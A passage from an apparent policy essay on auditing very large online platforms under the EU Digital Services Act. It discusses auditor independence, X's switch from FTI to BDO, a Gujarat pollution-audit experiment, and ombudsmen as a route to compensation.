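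The auditors' methods are part of the reason. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) studied the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which used techniques from financial auditing, such as reading documents, interviewing managers and watching a procedure. These techniques suit accounting controls, which usually keep working from one day to the next, but work badly for a system whose behaviour depends on the user and changes with each update.

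Relying on the platform's own explanations is also risky. Solarova and colleagues cite research which found that TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. The researchers want auditors to simulate users and record what the system does, which is roughly what the inspector with ten phone-selling accounts would do.

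### When the audited company chooses the auditor

Platforms also influence what auditors check. The 2025 audit report on X makes the company responsible for interpreting the requirements and developing benchmarks where needed. Some of this is unavoidable, because the DSA sets few precise standards. But a platform that sets its own accuracy benchmark could pass its audit with an agent that wrongly closes one account in ten.

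X's change of auditor is the most worrying case so far. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reports that X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only one of the first 19 to give a negative opinion on how a platform handled systemic risks. FTI criticised X for not properly assessing how its content recommendations, moderation and advertising affected those risks. X declined to follow FTI's advice, saying the Commission was still investigating and might disagree with FTI. X then replaced FTI with BDO.

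BDO gave no opinion on the duties under investigation. It was following guidance from an industry group to which EY, Deloitte and KPMG also belong, and those three firms had carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. The group says the European Commission may have evidence the auditor hasn't seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. Either way, the public gets no independent opinion on the duties that most need one. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion in 2025 for the same reason, and the Commission, not the auditor, got Meta to improve its appeal forms a year later.

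One company's change of auditor doesn't prove that harsh auditors lose their clients, and Scott and Jahangir report that in 2026 FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Better evidence comes from environmental auditing, where Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. In the experiment, some received a randomly assigned auditor, who earned a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might repeat the measurements.

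The ordinary auditors had systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was usually higher. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and their factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the fee, the assignment or the repeat checks. But it suggests that, under the DSA, the Commission could assign the auditors itself and collect their fees from very large platforms, as it already does with the yearly supervision fee.

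### Public auditors and ombudsmen

Public auditors already work under rules like these. Parliament funds the UK's National Audit Office, whose head serves a single ten-year term and can't be reappointed. Government departments can't replace the office after a bad report, and a parliamentary committee questions officials in public about the office's findings. In Bovens's terms, the auditor supplies the information and the committee acts as the forum. DSA audits go to the Commission and national regulators, but they are less closely tied to any judgement. The European Board for Digital Services (2026) used them as a source for its yearly report on systemic risks, but stated that the report did not assess any platform's compliance.

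Public auditors can also examine algorithms. In 2022, the Netherlands Court of Audit tested nine algorithms used by the Dutch government and found that only three met all its basic requirements. The police hadn't checked whether their system for predicting crime was biased. But public auditors usually have no authority over private companies, so they couldn't audit the phone seller's platform or the toy shop's bank.

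An ombudsman would help the toy shop more than an audit, because audits rarely get individual customers their money back. If the shop were British, it could complain free of charge to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which takes cases from small businesses as well as consumers. The ombudsman can demand the bank's records and order the bank to pay compensation, and the decision is binding on the bank if the shop accepts it. Banks fund the service through a levy and case fees, regardless of who wins.

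The EU's dispute bodies for platforms are funded similarly to the British service, but they compete for complainants and can't issue binding decisions. The British service has no competitors, so it has less reason to please either side. That comparison and the Gujarat experiment both suggest that who chooses an auditor or dispute body matters more than who pays it.

Some ombudsmen have much weaker powers. In March 2024, the UK's parliamentary ombudsman recommended compensation for women whom the government had failed to inform properly about a higher pension age. The government apologised that December but refused to pay. A platform can also refuse to comply when Appeals Centre Europe rules against it, and unlike the government, it doesn't have to face a debate in parliament.

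Even a strong ombudsman hears only from people who complain. If 50 toy shops report that an AI agent froze their accounts in December, the ombudsman can compensate them and warn the financial regulator that the agent has probably frozen other accounts.
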